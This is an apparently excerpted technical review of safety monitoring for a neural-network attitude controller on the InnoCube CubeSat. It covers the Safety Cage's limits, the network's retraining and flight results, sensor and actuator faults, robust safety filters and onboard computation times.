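The team's protective software, the Safety Cage, follows a design in the *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common engineering standards through ECSS. The handbook's guidance is not binding. It focuses on networks trained on collected data and covers reinforcement learning only briefly, but its advice on containing a learned component applies to both kinds of network.

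In the handbook, a safety cage is a set of rules that block every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one. Each rule pairs a condition with an intervention, which either prevents a change in the system (inhibition) or forces one (action). ECSS recommends building the cage from conventional software or hardware, on the principle "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", since a second learned model could introduce its own failures.

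A cage can also reduce how strictly engineers must develop the learned software. ECSS standards sort software into four criticality categories, from A (the most dangerous) to D. If a controller's failure could end the mission and nothing else would prevent the loss, the controller belongs in category B. Adding a software cage that can prevent the loss moves the controller down to C, but the cage must then meet the requirements for B. The handbook does not cover machine learning in category A.

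Before designing the rules, engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the effects through the system. A controller might send no command, the wrong command, or a command at the wrong time, and its inputs might be missing or out of range. Djebko and colleagues used an extended version of this analysis, which also ranks failures by severity and likelihood, and identified three main dangers.

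The most obvious risk was that a faulty controller would use the reaction wheels to spin the satellite faster than 20 degrees per second. That could strain the flexible antenna rods, weaken the radio link and make it harder to keep the solar panels in sunlight. Switching off wheels that had absorbed momentum from outside torques could also spin the satellite up, because the wheels would return that momentum to the body as they slowed.

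The third danger was a long series of wrong magnetorquer commands. Each of InnoCube's coils has a magnetic moment of about 0.35 A m², which produces a torque of at most 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ N m in a typical field of 3 × 10⁻⁵ tesla. If that torque always acted in the worst direction, one coil would take about five and a half minutes to spin the satellite from rest to 20 degrees per second about its long axis, Z, and almost 24 minutes about X or Y.

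The Safety Cage responds to these dangers in two ways. First, it clips commands that exceed the limits on wheel speed and acceleration. If the network commands a wheel acceleration of 300 rpm per second and the limit is 100, the wheel receives a command of 100. Clipping works like a very simple safety filter that needs no equations of motion or solver. But it can change the direction of the total torque, as the limiter in the AFIT study can.

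A separate monitor runs in parallel with the control loop. It receives all the attitude control subsystem's measurements, including wheel speeds and rotation rates, and compares them with limits that operators can change by radio. When a value exceeds its limit, the monitor disables the active controller and puts the subsystem into an idle state, in which it sends no commands to the wheels or magnetorquers. After a set time, the software also switches the wheels off to save power. The controller stays disabled until an operator resets the system, so this is a latched switching design with the idle state as its backup.

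| Limit | What the hardware allows | First flight | Later flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed, X / Y / Z | 16,400 rpm each | 1,000 / 1,000 / 500 rpm | 1,500 / 1,500 / 700 rpm |
| Wheel acceleration | 336 rpm/s | 50 rpm/s | 100 rpm/s |
| Body rate about each axis | No set limit | 20 degrees/s | 20 degrees/s |
| Length of experiment | No set limit | One ground pass | 15 minutes |

### What the wheel limits guarantee

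A cap on wheel speed also limits how fast any controller can spin the satellite. Suppose the body and wheels together have no angular momentum and no outside torque acts on them. Whatever momentum a wheel gains, the body must then hold in the opposite direction. For a wheel of inertia D and speed ψ, turning a body of inertia J about the same axis,

Jω = −Dψ

so the body rate can never exceed Dψ_max / J. The bound holds even when the satellite turns about several axes at once, because the coupling term in Euler's equation, ω × (Jω + h), is zero when the total momentum is zero.

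InnoCube's wheels each have an inertia of 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ kg m². At 1,500 rpm, or 157 radians per second, a wheel holds 8.9 × 10⁻³ N m s of angular momentum. Dividing this by the satellite's inertia about the X axis gives a bound on its rotation rate of 0.208 radians per second, or 11.9 degrees per second. The table gives the bound for each axis in degrees per second. The last column shows the rates the wheels could produce at 30 mN m s, the maximum momentum in the satellite's specifications.

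| Axis | Satellite's inertia (kg m²) | First-flight limits | Later limits | Wheels at 30 mN m s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0428 | 8.0 | 11.9 | 40.2 |
| Y | 0.0422 | 8.1 | 12.1 | 40.7 |
| Z | 0.00985 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 174.5 |

The long, thin satellite turns more than four times as easily about Z as about X, but the Z wheel's speed limit is only about half the X wheel's. The first-flight wheel limits kept the bound on the satellite's rotation rate below 20 degrees per second on every axis. Relaxing them raised the bound for Z to 24 degrees per second, so that axis needs the separate rate cutoff. Capping the Z wheel at about 575 rpm would have kept the bound just under 20.

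The limit on acceleration gives the monitor time to act. If a faulty controller accelerates the Z wheel at the permitted 100 rpm per second, the satellite's rotation passes 20 degrees per second after 5.8 seconds, and the wheel reaches its speed limit 1.2 seconds later. At the motor's full torque, the rotation would pass 20 degrees per second after 1.7 seconds. The control loop runs once a second, so a monitor running at the same rate would get only one or two measurements in that time.

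The cutoff matters more when the satellite starts with some momentum. At the start of the first flight, the satellite was turning at 2.3 degrees per second about Y and 1.7 about Z. As it turned, that momentum could end up entirely along Z, where it would rotate the satellite at 10 degrees per second. With the Z wheel also at its limit, the satellite could reach 27 degrees per second. Even the stricter limits therefore guaranteed a rate below 20 degrees per second only if the satellite started at rest. The magnetorquers and the satellite's own magnetism can also add momentum during an experiment.

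These bounds depend on the wheel's inertia, which is uncertain. One hardware table in *LeLaR* gives a maximum momentum of 30 mN m s per wheel, but another gives an inertia and a top speed that together imply about 98 mN m s. If 30 mN m s is the momentum at top speed, the inertia would be 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ kg m². The later limits would then cap the body rate at 3.7 degrees per second about X and 7.5 about Z, well below the cutoff.

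The flight telemetry published by Djebko and colleagues could show which figure for the X wheel's inertia is right. To turn the satellite 1 degree per second faster about X, the wheel must change speed by about 126 rpm if it has the larger inertia, but by about 408 rpm if it has the smaller one.

### The first flight and the retraining

The network first controlled InnoCube on 30 October 2025, during a pass of about nine minutes over the ground station. The University of Würzburg described the manoeuvre as a world first. The satellite began 149 degrees from its target and settled in 114 seconds, meaning that the error about each axis then stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds. During the remaining four and a half minutes of data, the largest error was 0.66 degrees.

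These pointing errors, and those below, measure how closely the network brought the satellite's estimated attitude to the target. The true attitude may have differed, because InnoCube has no star tracker and its software estimated attitude in these experiments only by adding up gyroscope readings.

The network was trained with the full range of the wheels and no limit on the satellite's turning rate. Shortly before the flight, the team tightened the limits, and clipping then left the network with about a seventh of the wheel acceleration it had learned to use. The network still worked with less acceleration, but clipping did not make it account for the rate limit. On a long turn, the satellite might exceed 20 degrees per second and trigger a shutdown even if the software had no fault.

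Djebko and colleagues therefore continued the training from the existing weights, with the new limits built into the simulator. The additional training lasted a billion steps of one second each, equivalent to about 32 years of flight. They also let the simulated satellite start at up to 5 degrees per second about each axis. A new penalty discouraged fast rotation:

penalty = 5 × Σ max(0, |ω_k| − 10)²

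where ω_k is the rate about axis k in degrees per second. The penalty starts at 10, a threshold that InnoCube's operators recommended to leave a buffer below the cutoff. ECSS likewise suggests adding the distance from a cage's limits to the training score, both to reduce interventions and to improve the model's performance. But a penalty only makes violations less likely, so the cutoff has to remain in place.

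Another new term penalised abrupt changes in the wheel commands. It stopped the network from switching rapidly between strong torques in opposite directions to reduce the rate penalty. Reversing one wheel's command from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other lost the network 200 points, and it could gain at most 21 points per second under the new scoring.

### Flights of the retrained network

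By December, InnoCube could carry out a stored list of commands without a connection to the ground. An operator could no longer stop a bad manoeuvre in time, so the satellite depended on the Safety Cage. The team limited these unsupervised experiments to 15 minutes to keep the satellite safe and save power.

To repeat a manoeuvre, the software replaced the satellite's attitude estimate with a chosen starting value. The network then calculated the error relative to its fixed target and turned the satellite to remove it. On 17 December the satellite performed seven manoeuvres, two minutes apart. The first began from its existing attitude, about 27 degrees from the target. The other six were the same 120-degree turn. Djebko and colleagues also simulated the sequence, using the satellite's actual starting attitude and rotation rate.

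| Manoeuvre | Settling time in orbit | Settling time in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 s | 14 s |
| 2 | 92 s | 38 s |
| 3 | 66 s | 38 s |
| 4 | 44 s | 36 s |
| 5 | 96 s | 38 s |
| 6 | 74 s | 38 s |
| 7 | 44 s | 36 s |

The network pointed about as accurately in orbit as in simulation. After settling, its average error was at most 0.13 degrees about any axis, and its largest momentary error was 0.91 degrees. But the six identical turns averaged 69 seconds in orbit and 37 in simulation, and their times varied much more in orbit. The simulator did not include the real wheels' delayed starts and erratic behaviour at low speeds.

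Two days earlier, the network had completed six more varied manoeuvres, including five turns of 120 to 180 degrees. It settled each time in 52 to 124 seconds, and its errors then stayed below 0.9 degrees. Two of the turns were within a degree of 180, where noise can make a quaternion controller alternate between the two directions of rotation. The network completed them in 102 and 66 seconds.

Settling time varied widely with conditions in single manoeuvres earlier in the month. On 13 December the satellite settled in 58 seconds, even though it was initially rotating at 6 degrees per second about Z and its wheels were slow to start. On 8 December it took 132 seconds because a wheel repeatedly failed to respond to commands.

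### The default controller

The team also flew both December sequences with InnoCube's default controller, a proportional-derivative law like the one derived earlier. In the software's units, the commanded wheel acceleration is

−k_p sgn(δq₄) δq_v − k_d (1 + |δq_v|²) ω

with k_p = 670 and k_d = 2,500 for X and Y, and about a fifth of those values for Z. The added factor in the second term increases the damping when the satellite is far from its target.

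| | Neural network | Default controller |
|---|---|---|
| Settled within 1 degree, repeated sequence | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Settled within 1 degree, varied sequence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Settling times when successful | 44–124 s | 66–134 s |

Djebko and colleagues had to relax the settling threshold to 1.8 degrees for the repeated sequence and 2 degrees for the varied one before the default controller counted as settled in every manoeuvre. Most of the large errors were about the Z axis.

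The network pointed more accurately than the default controller, but the comparison does not show that learned controllers are better than classical ones. Engineers designed the default controller for a mission that only needed to keep navigation antennas within about 90 degrees of straight up and, during some passes, a reflector within 17 degrees of a ground station. They tuned it by hand before launch, without aiming for high performance, and did not adjust it afterwards. The network's training rewarded errors below 1 degree. A retuned classical controller, perhaps with a term for accumulated error, might have done as well.

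Djebko and colleagues include the default controller's results for context, not to rank the two controllers. They note that it moved the satellite more smoothly than the network, which tended to command the wheels more aggressively. These commands caused no problems in the short experiments, but they could affect wheel wear if the network controlled a satellite for years.

### An untested shutdown

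Djebko and colleagues report that no experiment triggered a Safety Cage intervention. The flights therefore show that the network could work within the limits, but they do not test whether the monitor would stop a faulty controller. They describe only 16 network manoeuvres, so even with no shutdowns, the true rate at which one would be needed could still be as high as about one in six.

The manoeuvres were also unlikely to come close to the cutoff. Given the stated wheel inertia, a direct 120-degree turn at the full permitted torque would take 19 seconds and reach a peak rate of about 7.4 degrees per second on each axis, and the network turned the satellite more slowly.

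Operators could test the shutdown safely because they can change its limits by radio. They might lower the rate limit to 3 degrees per second and command an ordinary turn. The satellite would soon exceed the temporary limit, and the telemetry would show whether the monitor detected the violation, how long it took to disable the network and what the wheels did next.

Idling is a reasonable fallback for InnoCube. Solar panels cover all four long sides, so the satellite gains more energy than it uses even while tumbling, and it can wait for an operator. Idling could be dangerous for a CubeSat whose only solar panel stopped edge-on to the Sun, or for one with a camera that must never face the Sun. InnoCube's cage has no pointing limits, though it does limit body rate, unlike the AFIT decision module.

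The idle state does not actively stop the satellite's rotation. If the wheels took all their momentum from the body, the body slows down again as friction stops the wheels. If they absorbed it from outside torques while the body was still, switching them off spins the body up. This is an example of ECSS's warning that a system can pass through other unsafe states on its way from an unsafe state to a safe one. The cap on wheel speed limits the spin-up. If the body starts at rest, one wheel at the cap could add about 12 degrees per second about X or Y, or 24 about Z.

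The cage is also not fully independent of the network, because both run as modules of the same attitude-control software. For category B applications, ECSS advises that the learned software and its cage share as little hardware as possible, including power and memory. InnoCube's arrangement is easier to fit into a small satellite, but one computer failure could disable both the network and the cage.

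In January 2026, the University of Würzburg's *One year in space* (2026) described the satellite as fully functional and announced further experiments with the network before the project's funding ended that June. Djebko and colleagues want the network to control the magnetorquers as well so that it can unload the wheels, which would require experiments longer than 15 minutes. Unloading was expected to take 2,000 seconds. In that time, a single misdirected magnetorquer coil could make the satellite rotate faster than 20 degrees per second about any of its axes, and the wheel limits could not prevent it.

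## Wrong measurements, disturbances and failing actuators

A satellite can exceed its limits even when its runtime assurance software has no faults. The monitor compares estimates with limits, and the estimates may be wrong. The safe set also depends on a model of the satellite, and that model no longer holds if an unexpected torque acts on the body or a reaction wheel stops responding. InnoCube's flights provide data on most of these problems.

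### Shared sensors

If the monitor and the primary controller use the same gyroscope, a gyroscope fault affects both. For example, if the reading for one axis sticks at zero during a turn, the controller detects no motion and keeps applying torque. The monitor compares the same zero with a limit of 20 degrees per second and takes no action. Running the monitor as a separate module, as InnoCube's Safety Cage does, does not protect against this fault.

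A different type of sensor can reveal a wrong measurement. When the total angular momentum is close to zero, a wheel's speed indicates how fast the satellite is rotating. With InnoCube's Z wheel at its 700 rpm limit, the satellite should be turning at about 24 degrees per second, so a gyroscope reading of zero would be inconsistent with the wheel speed. A magnetometer could then show which sensor is wrong, because the measured direction of the Earth's field changes as the satellite turns.

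### Attitude from gyroscopes alone

Djebko and colleagues relied on gyroscopes because InnoCube's software could not yet combine sun sensor and magnetometer readings into an accurate, continuous attitude estimate. Gyroscopes alone would not be enough to enforce a Sun exclusion cone because they measure only changes in attitude. If the starting attitude were arbitrary, the calculated angle between a camera and the Sun would be unrelated to the real angle.

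The attitude estimate drifts even when the starting attitude is correct. In vacuum-chamber tests without temperature correction, the bias of the Z gyroscope varied with a standard deviation of about 0.08 degrees per second. The table shows how a constant bias of that size would affect a camera that must stay 40 degrees from the Sun.

| Time since the last absolute measurement | Possible error | Angle the monitor must enforce | Share of the sky ruled out |
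|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 40° | 12% |
| 1 minute | 5° | 45° | 15% |
| 5 minutes | 24° | 64° | 28% |
| 15 minutes | 73° | 113° | 70% |

Calibration in orbit revealed a much larger bias of 0.76 degrees per second about the Y axis. Left uncorrected, it would have added 91 degrees of error in two minutes.

A sun sensor mounted beside the camera would be a simpler safeguard. It measures the Sun's direction relative to the satellite's body, so the monitor needs no attitude estimate, clock or orbit model. The sensor would give no warning in eclipse, so the satellite would have to be in an attitude known to be safe at sunrise.

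### Errors from the arithmetic

Even with perfect sensors, calculation errors can make a satellite appear to break a limit when it has not. In Gross's 257 simulated manoeuvres, the quaternion errors described earlier made 5 runs appear to miss even the looser pointing threshold of 1 degree. They also made 12 runs appear to miss the looser threshold for total drift, and 3 runs appear to miss the one for rise time. Rescaling the quaternion removed these apparent violations too.

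The length of the time step also affects accuracy. After 200 simulated seconds, some of Gross's calculated values were off by 30% with ten steps a second and by 0.3% with a thousand.

The same problem occurs when flight software integrates gyroscope readings or simulates a recovery. If a satellite turns at 20 degrees per second and the software uses the simplest integration rule with one-second steps, the calculated angle falls behind by 0.2 degrees every second. Rescaling the quaternion does not help, because it corrects only the length. Treating each step as a rotation at constant speed removes most of this error.

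### False trips and late ones

On 15 December 2025, the measured speed of InnoCube's Z wheel jumped by about 185 rpm. The satellite's attitude did not change, so Djebko and colleagues concluded that the jump was a measurement error. The wheel's limit is 700 rpm, so if it had been turning faster than about 515 rpm, the false reading would have exceeded the limit. A monitor that acted on a single reading would then have shut down a healthy controller, and an operator would have had to reset it.

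A monitor could filter out a spike lasting one or two readings by waiting for three consecutive readings above the limit. But with one reading per second, a real fault could then continue for up to three seconds after the wheel passed its limit. At the permitted 100 rpm per second, the wheel would gain up to 300 rpm in that time. If the fault also disabled the acceleration limit, the motor could add 336 rpm per second.

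Another option is to act on one reading but raise the threshold to 900 rpm. The table compares the highest wheel speeds before shutdown and, in brackets, the resulting rotation of a satellite that started at rest.

| Rule | Wheel accelerating at 100 rpm/s | Wheel accelerating at 336 rpm/s |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 700 rpm | 800 rpm (28°/s) | 1,036 rpm (36°/s) |
| Three readings above 700 rpm | 1,000 rpm (35°/s) | 1,708 rpm (59°/s) |
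| One reading above 900 rpm | 1,000 rpm (35°/s) | 1,236 rpm (43°/s) |

Both remedies would tolerate the observed spike, but the higher threshold gives better protection against a fast fault. Checking the gyroscope would be better still. A real change of 185 rpm in wheel speed would alter the satellite's rotation by about 6 degrees per second, or 2 if the smaller of the two published wheel inertias is right. Both are far above the gyroscope's random noise of about 0.01 degrees per second, so if the gyroscope showed no such change, the monitor could reject the spike without waiting.

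Wheel-speed readings are least reliable within 350 rpm of zero. For the Z wheel, that band covers half the permitted range.

### The satellite's own magnetism

Magnetised parts and electric currents make a satellite behave like a weak bar magnet, which the Earth's magnetic field twists. This residual dipole was unexpectedly strong in InnoCube. Djebko and colleagues estimated it by adjusting the dipole and the gyroscope bias until Euler's equation matched the recorded motion. They found a dipole of 0.459 A m², almost entirely along the X axis. To check the method, they switched on the magnetorquers one at a time and got roughly the strengths they expected.

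In a perpendicular field of 40 microtesla, the torque is

τ = 0.459 × 4 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ N m

This torque is about 40 times the magnetic torque in Tormey's simulation of SOC-i, but only about 1% of what one of InnoCube's wheels can produce. The wheels can easily resist it at any moment, but it keeps adding momentum to them. If the torque always acted in the same direction, a wheel limited to 1,500 rpm, where it stores 8.9 × 10⁻³ N m s, would reach that limit in about eight minutes.

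InnoCube uses its magnetorquers to cancel part of the dipole. One set can supply about 0.35 A m² along X, which leaves 0.109 A m² and extends the filling time to about 34 minutes. But a dipole along X produces torque about Y and Z, and the Z wheel is limited to only 700 rpm. That wheel would fill in about four minutes without compensation and about 16 with it, just longer than the 15-minute experiments.

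These are worst cases, because the torque changes direction. The field appears to turn through a full circle roughly twice per orbit when seen from a satellite that is in a near-polar orbit and holds its attitude relative to the stars. A torque that reversed on this cycle could still add about 0.017 N m s of angular momentum before reversing, nearly twice the Y wheel's limit. With compensation, the peak would be about 0.004 N m s, which even the Z wheel could just absorb.

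Compensating for the dipole also uses the full strength of the X magnetorquer, leaving none to help unload the wheels in that direction. A second set of magnetorquers could cancel the rest of the dipole, but both attitude-control computers would have to run at the same time, and the team rejected this for safety reasons.

The Safety Cage's idle state sends no commands to the magnetorquers, so the full dipole returns after a shutdown. In a steady field, the satellite would then swing like a compass needle. Starting from rest, it could reach about 5 degrees per second around the Z axis, well below the limit of 20.

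### Margins for unknown torques

The simplest way to allow for a disturbance is to make the barrier condition stricter. Suppose a disturbance can change the rotation rate about one axis by at most ξ each second. If ω is the rate and ω_max its limit, the filter permits an acceleration a only if

a ≤ γ(ω_max − ω) − ξ

At the limit, the satellite must brake at ξ or more, so its actuators must be stronger than the worst disturbance.

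An implicit filter needs a margin along the entire simulated recovery, because a disturbance pushes the satellite away from the predicted path. In 2024, van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surrounded that path with a tube wide enough to contain the true one. If the backup slows the rotation in proportion to its rate, with gain k, the tube's radius after τ seconds is

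δ(τ) = (ξ/k)(1 − e^(−kτ))

Like the boxes that Abate and colleagues compute, the whole tube must stay within the limit and end inside the backup set.

A general formula that ignores the backup's stabilising effect gives a margin of (ξ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1), where L measures how quickly nearby paths could separate. The choice of formula can decide whether the method is usable. InnoCube's uncompensated dipole can accelerate the satellite about its Z axis by 0.107 degrees per second squared. With k and L both equal to 0.1 per second and a 30-second simulation, the formula that includes the stabilising effect gives a margin of 1 degree per second, while the general formula gives 20.4, which exceeds the rate limit.

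In a simulation with a limit on total rotation rate, a standard filter broke the limit several times, while the robust version stayed within it. However, the guarantee has a gap in this example because the actuators were too weak to cancel the largest assumed disturbance. That disturbance was 0.1 rad/s² about an axis with an inertia of 12 kg m², which would take 1.2 N m to cancel, and the actuators could supply only 1 N m. The simulation did not reveal this gap because the simulated disturbance kept changing direction.

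The software can calculate these margins in advance, so the method adds almost no computing time. The main drawback is a smaller set of permitted states. The optimisation may also have no solution, in which case the software can apply the backup until a solution exists again.

Estimating the disturbance during flight can reduce the margin. In *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) compare the satellite's measured motion with the model's prediction and attribute the difference to a disturbance. In their simulation of a simple moving object, the filter allowed higher speeds than the worst-case method and kept the object safe.

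This method would help a satellite less when the disturbance changes quickly. By the paper's error formula, if the estimator has a gain of 0.1 per second and the magnetic torque has a constant size, the remaining uncertainty is about 2% of the original while the satellite holds its attitude. During a turn at 3 degrees per second, it is about 52%, because the magnetic field's direction changes quickly relative to the satellite. The method also needs more computation. For a state of four quaternion components and three angular rates, the computer must integrate 105 equations at each step instead of 56.

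*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, using a running estimate of unknown parameters in the equations of motion. On a satellite, these might include the strength of a worn actuator.

### Margins for wrong estimates

The monitor needs a separate margin for measurement error. If the estimated rotation rate may be wrong by up to δ, the monitor must keep the estimate at least δ below the limit. An implicit filter must also account for the error later in the simulation, because the simulated recovery starts from the wrong state and the real backup controller will act on further wrong estimates.

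*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that covers both effects. In simulations of a spacecraft with noisy gyroscopes and a rotation limit of 0.1 rad/s (5.7 degrees per second), the new filter kept the true rate within the limit, while a standard filter that treated the estimate as exact did not.

The margin shrinks as measurements accumulate. In this example, the largest possible estimation error fell from 0.02 to 0.003 rad/s. That reduction alone would raise the highest permitted estimate from 4.6 to 5.6 degrees per second, but the full method needs a somewhat larger margin to cover errors along the simulated recovery. Each new measurement can shift the estimate suddenly and make the filter's commands chatter near the boundary. Adding an allowance for the largest expected correction reduced the chatter.

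The guarantee holds only if the error bound is correct. The spacecraft example assumes both this bound and a maximum measurement error of 0.01 rad/s. InnoCube's uncorrected Y gyroscope bias, 0.013 rad/s, would have exceeded that maximum. The 2026 method also assumes that there are no disturbances, while the 2024 and 2025 methods assume that the state is known exactly. A satellite needs protection against measurement errors and disturbances at the same time. The boxes of Abate and colleagues may be a way to handle both, since the mathematics also allows the simulation to start from a range of possible states.

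### Wheels that respond late

InnoCube's wheels did not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, and the delay varied from wheel to wheel. In one manoeuvre the Z wheel responded first, then Y, then X.

With such a delay, a backup that had to switch the wheels on would fail. The satellite in the earlier stopping example can brake at 0.803 degrees per second squared. At 3 degrees per second, it needs 5.6 degrees to stop if the wheels respond at once, but 66 degrees if they take 20 seconds. At 6 degrees per second, it needs 142 degrees with the same delay. The wheels should therefore already be running whenever the backup may need them, although this uses some power and adds some wear.

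The wheels also sometimes failed to respond to commands near zero speed, as the X wheel did twice during the slow manoeuvre of 8 December. Keeping the wheels away from zero would avoid this, and the original controller was designed to keep them near 500 rpm in either direction. But 500 rpm is 71% of the later limit for the Z wheel, so holding it there would leave little room to absorb momentum in that direction.

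These delays make it harder to detect a wheel that has failed completely. A detector can compare each command with the resulting change in speed, but if it acts too soon, it will reject a working wheel that is slow to respond. Allowing 20 seconds after switch-on and less time afterwards would be a reasonable compromise. Until the detector identifies the failure, both the primary controller and the backup may be relying on a failed wheel.

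### Losing a wheel

A safety margin usually cannot cover the loss of a wheel. The missing torque can be as large as the wheel's full output, and on a satellite with one wheel per axis, nothing is left to replace it. The stopping distance calculated for the backup then no longer applies, and neither does the energy proof for the proportional-derivative law, which assumes torque about all three axes.

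A fourth wheel helps only if the software identifies which wheel has failed. When the AFIT satellite needs a torque about z, the software divides the command equally among the four tilted wheels. If one has failed, the satellite receives 75% of the intended torque and an unwanted sideways torque equal to 25% of the intended torque. Once the software identifies the failure, it can redistribute the command among the remaining three wheels.

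A satellite with only two working wheels needs a different controller. El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, trained neural networks for ArgoMoon, a 6U satellite with three wheels. They trained one network for normal operation and nine for failures, one for each combination of failed wheel and body axis to align with a target. They assumed that a failed wheel produced no torque.

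The networks for wheel failures aligned only one axis of the satellite and left rotation about that axis free, which would be enough to point a solar panel at the Sun. They performed best when the axis to be aligned was the failed wheel's axis. The two remaining wheels can tilt that axis directly, and rotation about it does not affect where it points. Aligning another axis is harder because the satellite may have to produce a rotation about the failed wheel's axis by combining turns about the other two.

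El Hariry and colleagues tested the controllers in 10,000 simulated runs, starting 144 to 180 degrees from the target. With all three wheels working, even the worst run came within 0.57 degrees of the target in under 100 seconds. After a wheel failed, accuracy depended on which wheel it was and which axis was chosen. The team also ran tens of tests with ArgoMoon's onboard computer and attitude-control hardware connected to a simulator. Training with random delays of 0.5 to 1 second helped the networks work on this hardware.

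These results do not show that the networks are a safe backup. Every test started with no momentum in the wheels or body. In orbit, a wheel may fail while it is storing momentum, which friction then transfers to the satellite. The networks also have no proof of stability, and the software must identify the failed wheel before it can choose among them. The study appeared online in 2025, but its text was written before ArgoMoon's launch and describes the launch as planned for 2022. It reports no flight results.

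### A backup on different hardware

The best protection against a shared fault is a backup that uses different sensors and actuators. One common method uses only a magnetometer and magnetorquers to stop a satellite's rotation, so it needs no gyroscope, attitude estimate or reaction wheel. As the satellite turns, the measured field changes direction. The software commands a magnetic dipole opposite to that change, which produces a torque against the rotation.

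The drawback of InnoCube's magnetorquers, as with the AFIT coils, is that they are slow. In a perpendicular field of 40 microtesla, one magnetorquer would take more than two and a half minutes to stop a rotation of 3 degrees per second about Y, and the satellite would turn about 240 degrees in that time. The magnetorquers must also be off while the magnetometer takes a reading.

This backup could therefore recover a tumbling satellite, but it could not stop a camera's view from sweeping across the Sun. A camera that sunlight can damage would need separate protection, such as a shutter triggered by its own sun sensor. On InnoCube, the residual magnetic dipole is stronger than the dipole any single magnetorquer can produce, so a magnetic backup would first have to cancel it.

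## Running and checking the software on a small onboard computer

Runtime assurance works only if the monitor finishes its calculation before the satellite needs the answer. On a small satellite, the monitor often shares one slow processor with the controller it checks. The flight software also differs from the model that engineers verified, because it rounds numbers, waits for other tasks and sometimes restarts.

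### Time and memory

InnoCube's attitude computer runs at 40 MHz and has 256 kB of RAM. The satellite's neural network has 39 inputs, three layers of 64 units and three outputs. Its 11,075 stored numbers need 44 kB at four bytes each. Djebko and colleagues left the network file uncompressed at about 105 kB, which is two fifths of the RAM.

One pass through the network takes about 38 milliseconds, less than 4% of the one-second control cycle. This is roughly 140 processor cycles per multiplication. The code could probably run faster, since the team made no special effort to optimise it.

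A monitor that only compares measurements with limits needs almost no time on such a processor, but one that simulates a recovery needs much more. Simulating 20 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, with 250 multiplications per step, would take 50,000 multiplications, or about 175 milliseconds at InnoCube's speed. That fits into a one-second cycle but not a 0.1-second one. An implicit safety filter must also calculate how each point on the simulated path depends on the starting state. For seven state variables, a straightforward program would need about 325,000 multiplications and 1.1 seconds, which is too long even for InnoCube's one-second cycle.

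Memory can also run out during a mission. According to Gross, the Mars rover Spirit shut down unexpectedly for ten days in 2004 because a software setting placed no limit on memory use as the rover's flash storage filled up. Flight software can avoid this by reserving at startup all the memory it will need.

### The slowest case

Worst-case execution time is the longest that a piece of code can take on a given processor, whatever its inputs. It is fairly easy to bound for a neural network of fixed size because the network performs the same multiplications for every input. A switch adds only the time for a few comparisons to the time that the two controllers need.

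The running time of an iterative solver, such as the one that finds a safety filter's nearest permitted command, is harder to bound. The solver improves a guess in rounds until it is accurate enough, and the number of rounds depends on the data. If the limits conflict, there may be no answer, and some solvers keep running until another part of the program stops them.

In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used processors from the Air Force Research Laboratory to time learned controllers and safety filters for one spacecraft inspecting another. The filters enforced six limits on position and speed. The table gives results for the Unibap iX10, a radiation-tolerant computer, with 10,000 test cases per configuration. The typical time is the mean of the middle half of the measurements.

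| | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.025 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Filter with explicit safe set | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Filter with backup simulated in 2 steps | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Filter with backup simulated in 20 steps | 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Filter with nonlinear solver | 4–15 ms | 1.5–60 s |

The filter in the last row checks where the spacecraft will be at the next control step, instead of how fast it is approaching a limit. This suits slow control loops, but the conditions are often nonlinear in the command, which rules out a quadratic program. The 60 seconds is when the researchers stopped the solver.

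The solver slowed down most when the primary controller behaved badly. In one setting, its longest run took 12 milliseconds with commands from the better-informed of two networks, but 17 seconds with random commands. Engineers who time a filter only with a well-behaved controller could therefore miss the delays that occur when the satellite most needs protection.

Dunlap and colleagues report the longest time they observed because the true worst case is often unknown. Even if 10,000 cases all finish within a given time, up to about 3 in 10,000 similar cases could still take longer. At ten control steps a second, that would be up to about 260 late answers a day.

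They conclude that every configuration except the nonlinear one can run ten times a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per step. Their figures for three commercial boards don't fully support this. On the smallest board, the explicit filter usually took 4.4 milliseconds but once took 148. These boards ran Python, so a pause elsewhere in the software may have caused the delay. On another board, a filter that simulates the backup took up to 543 milliseconds, although that row of the table is so similar to one for the nonlinear filter that it may be an error. An overview of the research programme, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), puts the longest times for most configurations well below 2 milliseconds on both kinds of processor, but in the original tables every filter's longest time on the commercial boards exceeded 4 milliseconds.

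The results also provide little evidence about the cheapest satellites. The iX10 can draw almost 40 W, while the solar panels of the SOC-i CubeSat supply about 3.2 W on average. The iX10's clock is 90 times as fast as InnoCube's, and it performed a neural network's multiplications about 10,000 times as fast. The explicit filter typically takes 0.12 milliseconds on the iX10. On InnoCube, it would take about 11 milliseconds if run time scaled with clock speed alone, but more than a second if it scaled with the speed of the neural network's multiplications. Only a test on the flight processor can show which estimate is closer.

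A deadline can guard against a slow solver. At each step, the software can compute the backup's command before it starts the solver, then send that command if the solver has not finished by the deadline. The designer must still include the permitted delay in the stopping distance.

### Planning turns on SOC-i

*SOC-i* (Reynolds, Caylak and colleagues, 2021) describes how a satellite's student team prepared to run an optimiser on board. The program, SOAR, plans a whole turn before the satellite moves. The plan has to keep the Sun in view of a sun sensor and away from the camera, and limit the turning rate and wheel torque. SOAR looks for a turn that meets these conditions and uses little torque, as a stand-in for electrical power.

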